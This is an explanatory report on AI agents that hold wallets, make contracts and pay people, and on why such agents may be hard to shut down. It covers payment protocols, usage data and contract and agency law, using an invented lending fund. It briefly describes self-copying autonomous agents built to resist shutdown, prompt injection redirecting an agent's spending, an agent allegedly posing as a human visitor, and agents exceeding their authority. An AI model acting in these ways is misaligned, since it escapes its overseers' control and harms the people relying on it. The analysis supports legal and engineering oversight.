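# AI agents that make contracts, hold money and pay people: why they may be hard to shut down, and what law can do about it

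## What an AI agent needs to take part in the economy

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out actions through software tools without a person approving each step. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A user sets a goal, and the agent breaks it into steps, calls web services and other programs to complete them, reads the results and continues. Developers have now given such systems access to money, so an agent can draw on an account or hold a wallet, buy services, agree terms with other parties, manage assets and pay people. In some set-ups, no person checks the individual payments.

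This matters for control because switching off an agent can do more harm than switching off a chatbot, whose users lose only a convenience. If the agent collects loan repayments and pays savers every month, the savers may lose income and the borrowers may not know whom to pay. This raises three separate questions: whether anyone can stop the agent, whether those who can would choose to, and who is responsible for the debts and contracts it leaves behind.

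The principal is the person or company an agent acts for, and the operator is the person or company that runs the agent from day to day. If a shop rents a purchasing agent from a software firm, the shop is the principal and the firm is the operator. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer for personal use is both.

### What counts as an agent

Software has traded on financial markets for decades, so a useful definition has to leave a good deal out. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce, define an "autonomous financial agent" as software that runs on one or more large language models and meets four conditions:

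1. It keeps financial assets or means of payment over time, such as a wallet, an account or a payment credential that someone has delegated to it.
2. It plans and executes financial transactions independently.
3. It does so without human approval of each transaction.
4. It interacts with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks, exchanges and other agents.

A program that sells a share whenever the price drops below $50 falls outside the definition because it follows a fixed rule and does not plan. Mao and colleagues call it a programmatic trader. An assistant that fills in the payment form and waits for its user to confirm is a "co-pilot", and a chatbot that recommends a fund but cannot buy it is an "advisory agent".

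They also grade autonomy in four levels. At Level 0 the software only advises. At Level 1 it executes types of transaction that a human has approved beforehand, within strict limits, and humans decide the exceptions. At Level 2 it acts broadly within a policy, and humans review it from time to time. At Level 3 humans set only the goals and constraints. The distinction between agents and assistants is less sharp than the definition suggests, since a Level 1 agent may already make routine payments that nobody checks individually.

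*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) instead asks whether the software can create or discharge obligations. This test excludes a sophisticated customer-service bot that can do neither, but may include a simple script with authority over a wallet. It is arguably the better test for identifying who gets hurt when the software stops, because the failure of a simple script can cut people off from their savings just as the failure of a sophisticated one can. A language model still matters because it lets the system do work that nobody could reduce to rules in advance, such as negotiating with a new supplier, so people might come to depend on it for more kinds of work.

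### Two routes to money

An agent can reach money through the ordinary financial system. A human or a company opens a bank account or takes out a card and gives the agent limited power over it, such as a card number with a spending cap or a digital credential that works only for certain purchases. The account stays in the human's or company's name. Gong points out that software cannot just enter conventional finance as a counterparty. Someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, set permissions and allocate liability. Card companies are nevertheless building tools for this route. Dune's *Market Data Feeds*, a newsletter-style page from a blockchain data company, describes a Visa tool, still in beta, that lets agents make card payments from a command line.

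The other route is a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever can use the wallet's private key, a very large secret number that authorises transfers, controls the funds. Free software can instantly generate a key and a matching public address to which anyone can send funds. The network checks that a transfer carries a valid signature from the key, but not whether a person or a program produced it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that matter most for AI: people can create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification, transfers are irreversible, and programs can set the rules of settlement.

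Some companies combine the two routes by keeping wallets on behalf of their customers' agents and funding them from a shared pool, which makes the company an intermediary again. Mao and colleagues use the term "digital wallet" broadly enough to include such arrangements and delegated card credentials, so knowing that an agent "has a wallet" is not enough to know who else can use the key. A wallet alone also doesn't make an agent independent of the people who run its servers.

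Four more pieces of technology recur in this field.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that a group of computers maintains jointly, with no single owner holding the official copy. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the next entries. Blockchains are designed to stay available even when some participants are hostile, with varying success. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while other chains have had repeated ones. The basic design does not provide privacy.

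A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets when set conditions are met. Despite the name, it need not be a legal contract. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of a customer who wants a website and locks $500 in such a program. When the developer reports that the site is finished and the customer agrees, the program releases the money. If the customer disputes it, a judge named in the program decides after a seven-day wait.

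A stablecoin is a digital token, usually issued by a company, that is meant to keep the same value as a currency. An agent whose costs are in dollars has little use for a token that may lose a tenth of its value in a week, so agents mostly spend dollar stablecoins, especially USDC, which the company Circle issues.

Sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. It can also certify that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Storing an agent's private key there lets the program sign payments while preventing the company that runs the machine from copying the key, as long as the protection holds.

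### One payment under x402

In 1997 the internet's engineers reserved an error code, 402 "Payment Required", for paid web requests. Nobody could use it because, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, fixed card fees made payments below a dollar uneconomic, and the web turned to advertising. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revived the code in a payment protocol called x402, which the Linux Foundation now oversees.

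Suppose an agent needs an exchange-rate quote and a data company sells such quotes for one cent each. Both Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, and Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, describe essentially the same sequence:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the quote.
2. The data company's server returns code 402 with the payment terms: the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
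3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for a one-cent transfer of USDC, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A third party, which x402 terms a facilitator, verifies the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee ("gas").
5. The cent moves from the agent's address to the seller's, and the server returns the quote.

The agent does not need a customer account with the seller, and no one approves the purchase along the way. Hodge observes that the agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it, which leaves no place for a confirmation screen or review queue. A human may have set a budget beforehand, but x402 does not require one.

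### One payment under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to its documentation, existing payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent clicks instead, it is harder for the merchant to show that the customer wanted the purchase, or for the customer to show that she didn't. AP2 therefore uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what somebody has authorised.

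*Agents of Commerce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, illustrates the first version of the protocol with a purchase of running shoes. A buyer tells her agent to buy a certain model as soon as it goes on sale. The agent prompts her to set terms such as top price, size and colour, and her authorisation of those terms is the intent mandate. When the sale begins, the merchant signs the cart, which commits it to that exact order at that price. If the buyer is available, the agent shows her the cart. If she approves it, her device signs a cart mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the payment network, according to Vellum's *Google's AP2*, and the purchase goes through. If something goes wrong, the payment processor can compare the records to see where the purchase departed from her instructions.

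The next version of AP2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, reorganised the documents into a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money. Each has its own receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. This version also added what the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes as support for "Human Not Present" payments, in which the agent buys independently on instructions that the user authorised earlier. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives concert tickets as the typical case.

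Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. Google said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it wanted to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Nawrocki adds that the donation also helps Google stay at the centre of the field. According to the FIDO Alliance, people from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is now turning AP2 into a standard.

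The two protocols do different jobs, and a payment system could use both. An x402 payment publicly proves that a particular key signed a particular transfer, but it does not identify the person or organisation behind the key. Hodge notes that people can declare in public registries that they own an agent's address, but these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and most participants have not made one. AP2 provides the missing evidence of authority, at least for purchases where buyer and merchant both use it, but the mandate shows only what the user authorised. Visa concedes that it is unsettled who should pay when a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending. The candidates include the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model and the merchant.

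### The self-running corporation of 2013

People wanted software to run businesses before language models made it look practical. On 31 December 2013, Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, published *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, a proposal for a company without managers. Factories had already automated manual work, and he suggested automating management too. Buterin (2013) imagined a mission statement in code that "generates revenue, pays people to perform some function, and finds hardware for itself". The name came from online forums, and *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a history of the term, credits Stan and Daniel Larimer as well as Buterin with spreading it.

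Buterin pointed out that if the corporation's code runs on one machine, the machine's owner can shut it down or rewrite it to send himself all its money. He proposed spreading the program over many computers so that no single owner had that power. This made the private key a problem, because the corporation has to use it but no participant should hold all of it.

He first considered giving each of a thousand computers its own key and requiring 501 signatures for any payment. At about 70 bytes per signature, each transaction would take up roughly 35,000 bytes, and standard Bitcoin software by default did not relay transactions with scripts longer than 10,000 bytes. He preferred Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret into N pieces so that any K of them, but no fewer, can rebuild it. The computers can then calculate jointly on their pieces and sign a payment without any of them seeing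 the secret.

Running the corporation this way is slow because the work grows with the cube of the number of participants. Ten computers need on the order of a thousand steps and a thousand computers need a billion, which Buterin took to be about the practical limit. He concluded that only the core of the corporation should run this way and that it should buy complex thinking from outside contractors.

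In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, Buterin (2013) reduced the requirements to two capacities, thinking and maintaining capital. Cryptocurrency met the second requirement early. A language model can now do much of the thinking, but it usually runs on servers that a company owns, which brings back Buterin's original worry about the owner of the machine.

Buterin's vocabulary from 2014 is still useful. An "autonomous agent" needs no specific human involvement, and nobody even has to know that it exists. He pictured a cloud-computing business that uses its profits to rent more servers and copies itself onto them. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, which has "automation at the center, humans at the edges", the software makes the decisions and hires people for what it cannot do. A decentralised autonomous corporation is the variety that pays dividends to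 outside shareholders. Soon afterwards, Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Companies Start To Run Themselves?* said such a company could own capital and enter contracts, and warned that police and governments would find a badly programmed one very difficult to shut down.

### What is in use in late 2026

Published figures mostly cover x402, because its payments are recorded on public blockchains, where anyone can count them, while card purchases leave no public record. Base, the blockchain that carries most of the x402 traffic, belongs to Coinbase. Four counts are worth comparing. One comes from a report by the analytics firm Chainalysis, dated 14 October 2026, which FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) covered in Chinese. The others are Hodge's count for TRM Labs, an academic census by Ling and colleagues, and a count that Visa commissioned from the data company Artemis.

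| Count | Period | Chains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | to September 2026 | Base, Solana and others | over 165 million | over $50 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa, after removing identified wash and test activity | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

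In the Chainalysis data, 87% of these payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, and the largest category of purchase was the use of AI models, followed by data and search services. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents. *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, presents agents' growing use of cryptocurrency as a sign of a practical market for automated payments.

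That reading needs considerable caution, partly because an x402 payment looks on the blockchain like any other authorised USDC transfer of the same technical type. The web exchange that makes it an x402 payment happens off the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats a count of such transfers as an upper bound on the number of x402 payments. Ling and colleagues count only transfers that a known facilitator relayed.

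A larger problem is that people can make payments just for show. The facilitator covers the network fee, so a wallet owner can pay himself millions of times for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues traced payments on Base and classed 21% of them as fictitious, meaning that the payer and the payee were the same wallet or the money circulated in a closed loop. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments, nearly all to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

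Another 64% moved inside clusters of linked wallets. In one cluster, a funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. They made 31.6 million payments into a single hub, and 98% of the $415,765 that arrived there went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues note that some internal traffic may be legitimate bookkeeping by a company that holds wallets for its customers. Even so, only 15% of payments reached anyone outside a known cluster. They estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in network fees. They can only place real independent commerce between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million.

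A real customer may also not be an AI agent, since a scheduled script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same record. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. He then looked for behaviour typical of agents, such as varied amounts and, on the stricter of two tests, activity over several months. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value qualified, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge acknowledges that the test may be too strict, because it treats an agent that repeatedly buys one thing at a fixed price as a script. He estimates that agents currently spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402.

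The payment machinery works, but little money is spent through it. Allen and colleagues also conclude that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments in general. The x402 counts exclude other activity, such as agents that trade cryptocurrency portfolios directly through smart contracts, and agents inside banks. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 55% of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported involved some automated decision-making, though only a small share were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old, and the field changes quickly, so these figures may be out of date.

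### An invented lending fund

Micropayments for data are a poor guide to what happens when people depend on an agent's payouts, because a seller who loses a few cents a day hardly notices. The difficulties are easier to see in a larger case, such as the fund described below. The fund and its numbers are invented.

An AI agent runs a lending fund with $50 million from 10,000 savers. It has lent out $40 million in loans of $20,000 each and keeps the other $10 million in cash. It pays the savers $250,000 a month, a return of 6% a year. If the cash earns nothing, the loans must earn 7.5% a year to cover those payments, before defaults and running costs. The agent assesses applicants, agrees the terms of each loan, collects repayments and pays the savers, and no human approves the individual transactions. It operates at Level 3 in the scheme of Mao and colleagues.

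The fund's $10 million is almost as much as x402 had settled on three blockchains in its first sixteen months. The money could be in a bank account in a company's name, with the agent authorized to make transfers, or in a wallet as stablecoins, with the private key on the operator's server or inside sealed hardware. The savers would receive the same $25 a month either way, and would have no reason to notice the difference until someone tried to stop the agent.

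## Contracts that AI agents write and sign

Each of the invented fund's 2,000 borrowers has a loan agreement that nobody at the fund has read. If the agreements are valid and a person or company is the lender, the lender's rights and duties will outlast the agent. Neither condition is obviously met when software wrote the terms and agreed to them.

### Contracts and smart contracts

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, a contract usually requires an offer, an acceptance, an intention to create legal obligations, and consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something of value. A smart contract is a blockchain program that can carry out a contract, but either can exist without the other.

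The trades in Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore case described below, were contracts made without a smart contract. Programs made them on an exchange's own computers, and the court applied ordinary contract law. Van Loon v Department of the Treasury (2024) involved smart contracts that were not legal contracts. The US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that mix users' deposits to hide where the money came from. A federal appeals court held that the programs nobody could alter any longer were not property, partly because a contract needs at least two parties and there was no one on the other side of these programs.

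When a deal involves both a written agreement and code, the code may not contain the terms. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, notes in the guide to its model law on automated contracting that code often just carries out a contract whose terms are set out elsewhere. Suppose the fund's written agreement gives borrowers ten days' grace on a late payment, but the code sells their collateral after five. A court would have to work out what the parties agreed, and the code would be only one piece of evidence.

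### How an agent reaches an agreement

A baker asks the fund for $20,000 to buy an oven. The agent checks her accounts and sends her terms of 7.5% over five years. That message is an offer if a reasonable reader would take it as final and ready for her to accept. She asks for six years instead, which in common law ends the agent's offer and replaces it with a new one. The agent agrees, which forms a contract, although nobody at the fund knows the baker exists.

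An AI agent's contracts may be binding even though the software has no intentions that a court would recognise. Courts mostly judge intention by what a reasonable person would take the parties' words and conduct to mean. A company that puts a lending agent online and pays out the loans the agent agrees to is behaving as if it means to lend. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, US courts are likely to take this view and not strike down agreements merely because no human reviewed each step. The commentary warns that, as a result, an instruction as broad as "maximize yield" may commit businesses to deals that nobody specifically had in mind.

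Whether the agent had authority to agree is a harder question. If the fund's rules capped loans at five years, the agent had no permission to agree to six, and the baker had no way to know that. The fund will want to disown the extra year, and the baker can keep it only if the law treats the agent's agreement as the fund's.

### Attribution in US law

The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that initiate an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing the action or response at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough for modern AI agents. Under the Act, a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The courts are left to decide when an action is attributable.

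The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a template for state law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 recognises contracts between two electronic agents even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the terms they reached. Under section 9, an electronic signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone may prove this by any means, including by showing how well a security procedure works. For an AI agent, the evidence might be server logs, a record of the user's instructions or a signature made with a private key, although that signature alone does not show who used the key.

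Section 10 lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent avoid the result, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it and she reports it promptly. The rule protects an applicant who types $200,000 when she means $20,000, but not a fund whose agent makes the equivalent mistake. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but in their official comment they anticipated software able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the law.

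### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers systems that act without a person's review, even if their behaviour can't be predicted from their programming, and it applies from the first negotiation to the end of the contract.

Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed its formation. The contract can still be unenforceable for other reasons. For example, article 5 does not make the fund's loans enforceable if the fund lacks a required lending licence.

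Article 7 contains the attribution rule that E-SIGN lacks. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing acts, for example in the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise, an act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the act, and may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the kind of contract and the parties' usual practice. The person need not have known about the individual transaction. A shop that rents a purchasing agent from a software firm would therefore normally be the buyer, even though the firm runs the software. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, and its drafters avoided the word "decision" for what the systems do.

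The agent's actions count as the fund's even when the result is unexpected, such as when a misplaced decimal point leads it to lend at 0.75% instead of 7.5%. But under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the borrower may not rely on the agent's action if the fund could not reasonably have expected it and the borrower knew, or should have known, that the fund did not expect it. A borrower who had just seen 7.5% advertised on the fund's website might therefore lose the lower rate, while one who found 0.75% plausible, perhaps because the fund was running a promotion, would keep it.

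Uptake has been slow. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote, recommended the model law to all states. But UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of its texts, issued on 1 September, has no column for this model law and so records no enactment, though a country may have used it without appearing there. The precedents for wider use are good, since more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce (UN Information Service, 2024). A Commonwealth model law also aims to help member states adopt the newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

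Companies can meanwhile write their own rules. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* comes from a joint project with UNCITRAL. The project began because legislators have other priorities and may take a long time. Such terms work well between two firms that trade regularly, but they help less when an agent deals with a party it has no earlier agreement with.

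### Quoine and Air Canada

The best-known judgment on a contract that programs made by themselves is Quoine v B2C2, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used it. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some login details, so its quoting program stopped receiving market prices and placing orders. With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's software classed some customers' borrowed positions as having too little collateral and closed them by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data.

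Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing terms that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price.

In common law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. Programs have no state of mind, so the majority looked at that of B2C2's programmer, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that customers would trade at his fallback price by mistake, and he had not set it to exploit them. The majority added that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. Lord Mance dissented. In his view, the test was what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the prices,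 and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method suits software that does exactly what its programmer told it to do. An agent built on a language model may negotiate a price that no programmer considered, so asking what the programmer knew would often reveal nothing relevant. The trial judge in Quoine expressly left open the case of a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not depend on how the software arrived at the price. Article 8 of the model law is closer to his approach than to the majority's.

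Moffatt v Air Canada (2024) is often cited alongside Quoine, although it was not decided under contract law. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and did not have to check one page of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and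 fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it rested on negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. But the tribunal clearly rejected the argument that a company is not responsible for its software. California has since passed a statute barring a similar defence for harm outside contract.

Courts have so far said little about AI agents that shop. The first prominent dispute, Amazon's suit against Perplexity over its AI browser, was about access. According to Baker McKenzie, Amazon alleged that the agent entered password-protected pages through customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor. The district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, and did not accept that an agent necessarily has its user's permission to use a website. As of mid-2026, that order was on hold pending an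 appeal. If the court's view survives, a seller will be able to refuse to deal with a customer's agent even when the customer has authorized it to buy on her behalf.

### Does agency law fit software?

The law of agency, which courts developed long before computers, determines when one person's signature binds another. The standard summary of the American version is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Agency involves three parties: a principal, an agent who agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and a third party who deals with the agent. Under this law, an agent is always a person or an organisation, not a program.

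An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever the agent reasonably believes the request includes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss tells her at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She pays $150 for an overnight courier although the post costs $75. Nobody mentioned couriers or prices, but she probably had implied authority, and her boss must repay her.

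Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that the agent has permission, even if the agent has none. The baker would rely on it for the sixth year of her loan, pointing out that the fund put the agent on its website and published no limit on the length of loans.

A principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time. Apparent authority can last until outsiders have reason to know that the actual authority has ended. A firm that dismisses its buyer without telling its suppliers may have to pay for what the buyer orders the following week.

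Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds these doctrines a good guide to what can go wrong. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within months. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell, how to market it or whom to target, so the agent has to use its own judgment, as the assistant did with her courier. Human agents must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often. He is less hopeful about the traditional ways of controlling agents. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when people cannot interpret an AI agent's reasoning and it acts too fast for anyone to follow.

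Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law to software directly. A legal agency requires both sides to consent, and a program cannot. The law also disciplines agents by making them pay when they exceed their authority, which would not deter a program. Desai and Riedl propose that engineers treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent. Their main tool is the API, the interface through which one company's software accepts requests from another's. An online shop could set its API to reject any order that does not name the buyer and state the limits of the agent's authority. This would enforce a duty of disclosure that human agents sometimes neglect.

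This would let the fund's borrowers be sure of the lender's name before they signed. But it depends on borrowers having a well-designed interface and a reason to insist on knowing the name, and a baker who needs an oven will probably take the loan from whoever offers it.

The most sceptical treatment is *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference. It argues that people cannot say who fills which role in the agency relationship, because the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and the user who types a request all influence what the AI agent does. When a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a flight under $300, the software acts for the airline and she is the third party, though she may think of it as her agent. If a literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's book, the agency is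 the author's legal agent. The AI cannot be a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of the agency's. The paper concludes that the company providing the service is the only plausible legal agent and should carry full responsibility for what its software does. Companies often avoid this responsibility by capping their liability in the terms of service.

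These objections are strong against the claim that agency law will make AI agents loyal to their users, but they matter less to an outsider who wants to know whether a contract binds anyone. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the outsider reasonably believed, so a court can apply it without deciding what the software believed. Actual authority is harder to apply because it depends on what the agent believed. A court would have to ask instead how a reasonable person would have understood the same instructions. UNCITRAL's approach avoids this problem by treating the software as a tool and attributing everything it does to its user.

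The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the fund limits its agent to loans of $20,000 and the agent agrees to lend $200,000. Under the tool approach the loan is the fund's act, and the fund needs another ground for getting out of the contract, such as mistake. Under agency law the agent had no actual authority, so the borrower must show that the fund's conduct made a loan of that size look normal. She probably could if the fund's website advertised business loans with no upper limit, but probably not if it advertised "small loans up to $20,000". The tool approach is safer for outsiders, and it gives the fund more reason to build the limit into the software.

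### The fund's loans after the agent stops

Switching off the agent does not cancel any of the 2,000 loans, because each is between a borrower and the lender, and the agent was never a party to it. Together, the borrowers still owe the $40 million they borrowed, plus about $250,000 a month in interest.

Who the lender is depends on what the agreements disclose. If they name the company that operates the agent, that company is the lender. If they name another company for which the operator acts, that other company is the lender, because under the rules that Desai and Riedl describe, a contract made with proper authority for a disclosed principal binds only the principal and the outside party. The lender is harder to identify if the agreements give only a trading name or a wallet address. When a human agent conceals the principal's identity, the law makes the agent a party too, so that the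 other side has someone to hold to the contract. Software cannot take on that role, so the borrower would have to trace the person who used the system, with UNCITRAL's list of relevant matters as a guide in countries that adopt it. Asking who deployed and controlled the system would point to whoever set up the fund, while asking who benefited from it might point partly to the savers.

Once the agent has paid out a loan, the lender has done most of what it promised. It still has to accept payments, keep accurate balances, answer queries and release any security when the loan is repaid. People or other software can take over these tasks, and a standby operator could do so under an arrangement made in advance. Borrowers can keep paying into the same bank account or wallet if it still works. If it does not, they still owe the money, but the lender would struggle to charge them for paying late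 if it gave them no way to pay.

A few terms may depend on the agent itself, such as a clause that lets it reset the interest rate every month based on its view of the market. Article 6 of the model law accepts contracts whose terms draw on a changing source of information, but it does not cover what happens when the source disappears. A court might keep the last rate or substitute a reasonable one, and neither side could predict which.

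The lender is in a worse position on loans that it has agreed to make but not yet paid out. Suppose 30 applicants have signed and are waiting for $600,000 in total. The lender must pay them even if the agent was its only means of making payments, because it chose to switch the agent off, and common-law courts generally excuse a party only when the event was not its own doing. If it fails to pay, it owes each applicant compensation, such as the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. A regulator's order forbidding new lending could excuse the lender, unless the lender's own misconduct led to the order. If the lender is insolvent, the applicants will probably have to claim alongside its other creditors.

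Open offers are easy to overlook. Suppose another 50 applicants have offers of $20,000 that stay open for a week. In common law the lender can withdraw an offer at any time before acceptance, but the withdrawal has to reach the applicant, and switching off a server does not notify her. If she can still accept, for instance by emailing a signed form, the lender may have to make up to $1 million in new loans after it thought it had stopped lending. If she can only accept on a web page that no longer exists, the offer will probably lapse. German law binds the lender to an offer for its stated period unless the offer reserved a right to withdraw.

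Shutting down an AI agent has one advantage over dismissing a human agent, who can go on signing things in the principal's name. A program can't do this once the operator has stopped every copy and cancelled every credential, including payment authorisations that the agent issued earlier and that other companies' software may still hold. Until business partners hear that the agent has been shut down, they may reasonably treat messages from a leftover copy as coming from the fund.

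The agent's own purchases also need sorting into finished and continuing contracts. A quote bought for one cent through x402 is complete on delivery, but a yearly contract for credit reports continues, as do its bills, until the fund ends it under its terms.

The worst outcome could come from a smart contract that keeps running after the agent stops. Suppose the contract holds $30,000 of cryptocurrency as security for each of 2,000 loans, $60 million in all. Every month the agent reports which borrowers have paid, and the contract sells the security of any borrower whose payment goes unreported for 30 days. If the agent stops reporting, a month later the contract will treat all 2,000 borrowers as defaulters and start selling their security, even if every one of them has paid on time.

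No agreement would have permitted those sales, and article 7 would attribute them to whoever used the program, even if they were unexpected. The lender would owe the borrowers compensation, which it might not be able to pay, and it could not reverse the transfers. It can avoid this by taking over the reports or disabling the selling function before it stops the agent. If the code cannot be altered, someone has to keep sending the reports until the last loan is repaid, because they are the only protection left.

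## Assets and payouts: who controls, who owns, who is owed

The fund's loans remain debts whatever happens to the software, but its $10 million in cash helps the savers only if somebody can send it to them, and that person may not own it.

### Control, ownership and claim

Control is the power to move an asset, ownership is the legal title to it, and a claim is the right to be paid out of it. Different parties can hold each of these. Suppose a software firm runs the lending agent, a separate fund company is the lender, and the 10,000 savers have lent their money to the fund company. The software firm controls the stablecoins because it keeps the private key on its server, the fund company owns them, and the savers have claims because of their loans.

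The difference between control and ownership matters in a theft or a bankruptcy. A thief who copies the key gains control of the coins but does not own them, so the fund company can sue him for them if it can find him. If the software firm goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot take the coins, because the firm never owned them. The fund company may still have trouble getting the key from the firm's liquidator.

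A trust splits ownership. The trustee has legal title to the asset but must use it for the benefit of other people. If the fund company were a trustee for the savers, the savers would have more than a claim against the company, because the coins would in substance be theirs.

A blockchain records only who controls an asset. Anyone can look up an address and see that it holds $10 million, but they can't see from the record who legally owns the money or who is owed payment from it.

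### How easily a human can take the money back

An agent can hold funds in at least five ways. Here they run from the easiest for a human to undo to the hardest.

1. A capped delegated credential. The principal cancels the card number or token, and the money never has to move. Until then a cap of, say, $20,000 a day limits the damage.
2. An account in the fund company's name, with the agent authorised to make transfers. The directors tell the bank to remove the agent's access, but the whole balance is exposed until the bank acts. If the directors have disappeared, a court can freeze the account or appoint someone to take it over.
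3. A wallet that needs several signatures. Suppose there are three keys, any two of which can approve a payment, and the agent, the operator and a law firm have one each. The operator and the law firm can empty the wallet without the agent, unless one of them has lost its key or refuses to sign. But the agent cannot pay 10,000 savers a month without a second signature either. The operator may be tempted to let another program sign automatically, which removes the human check on payments.
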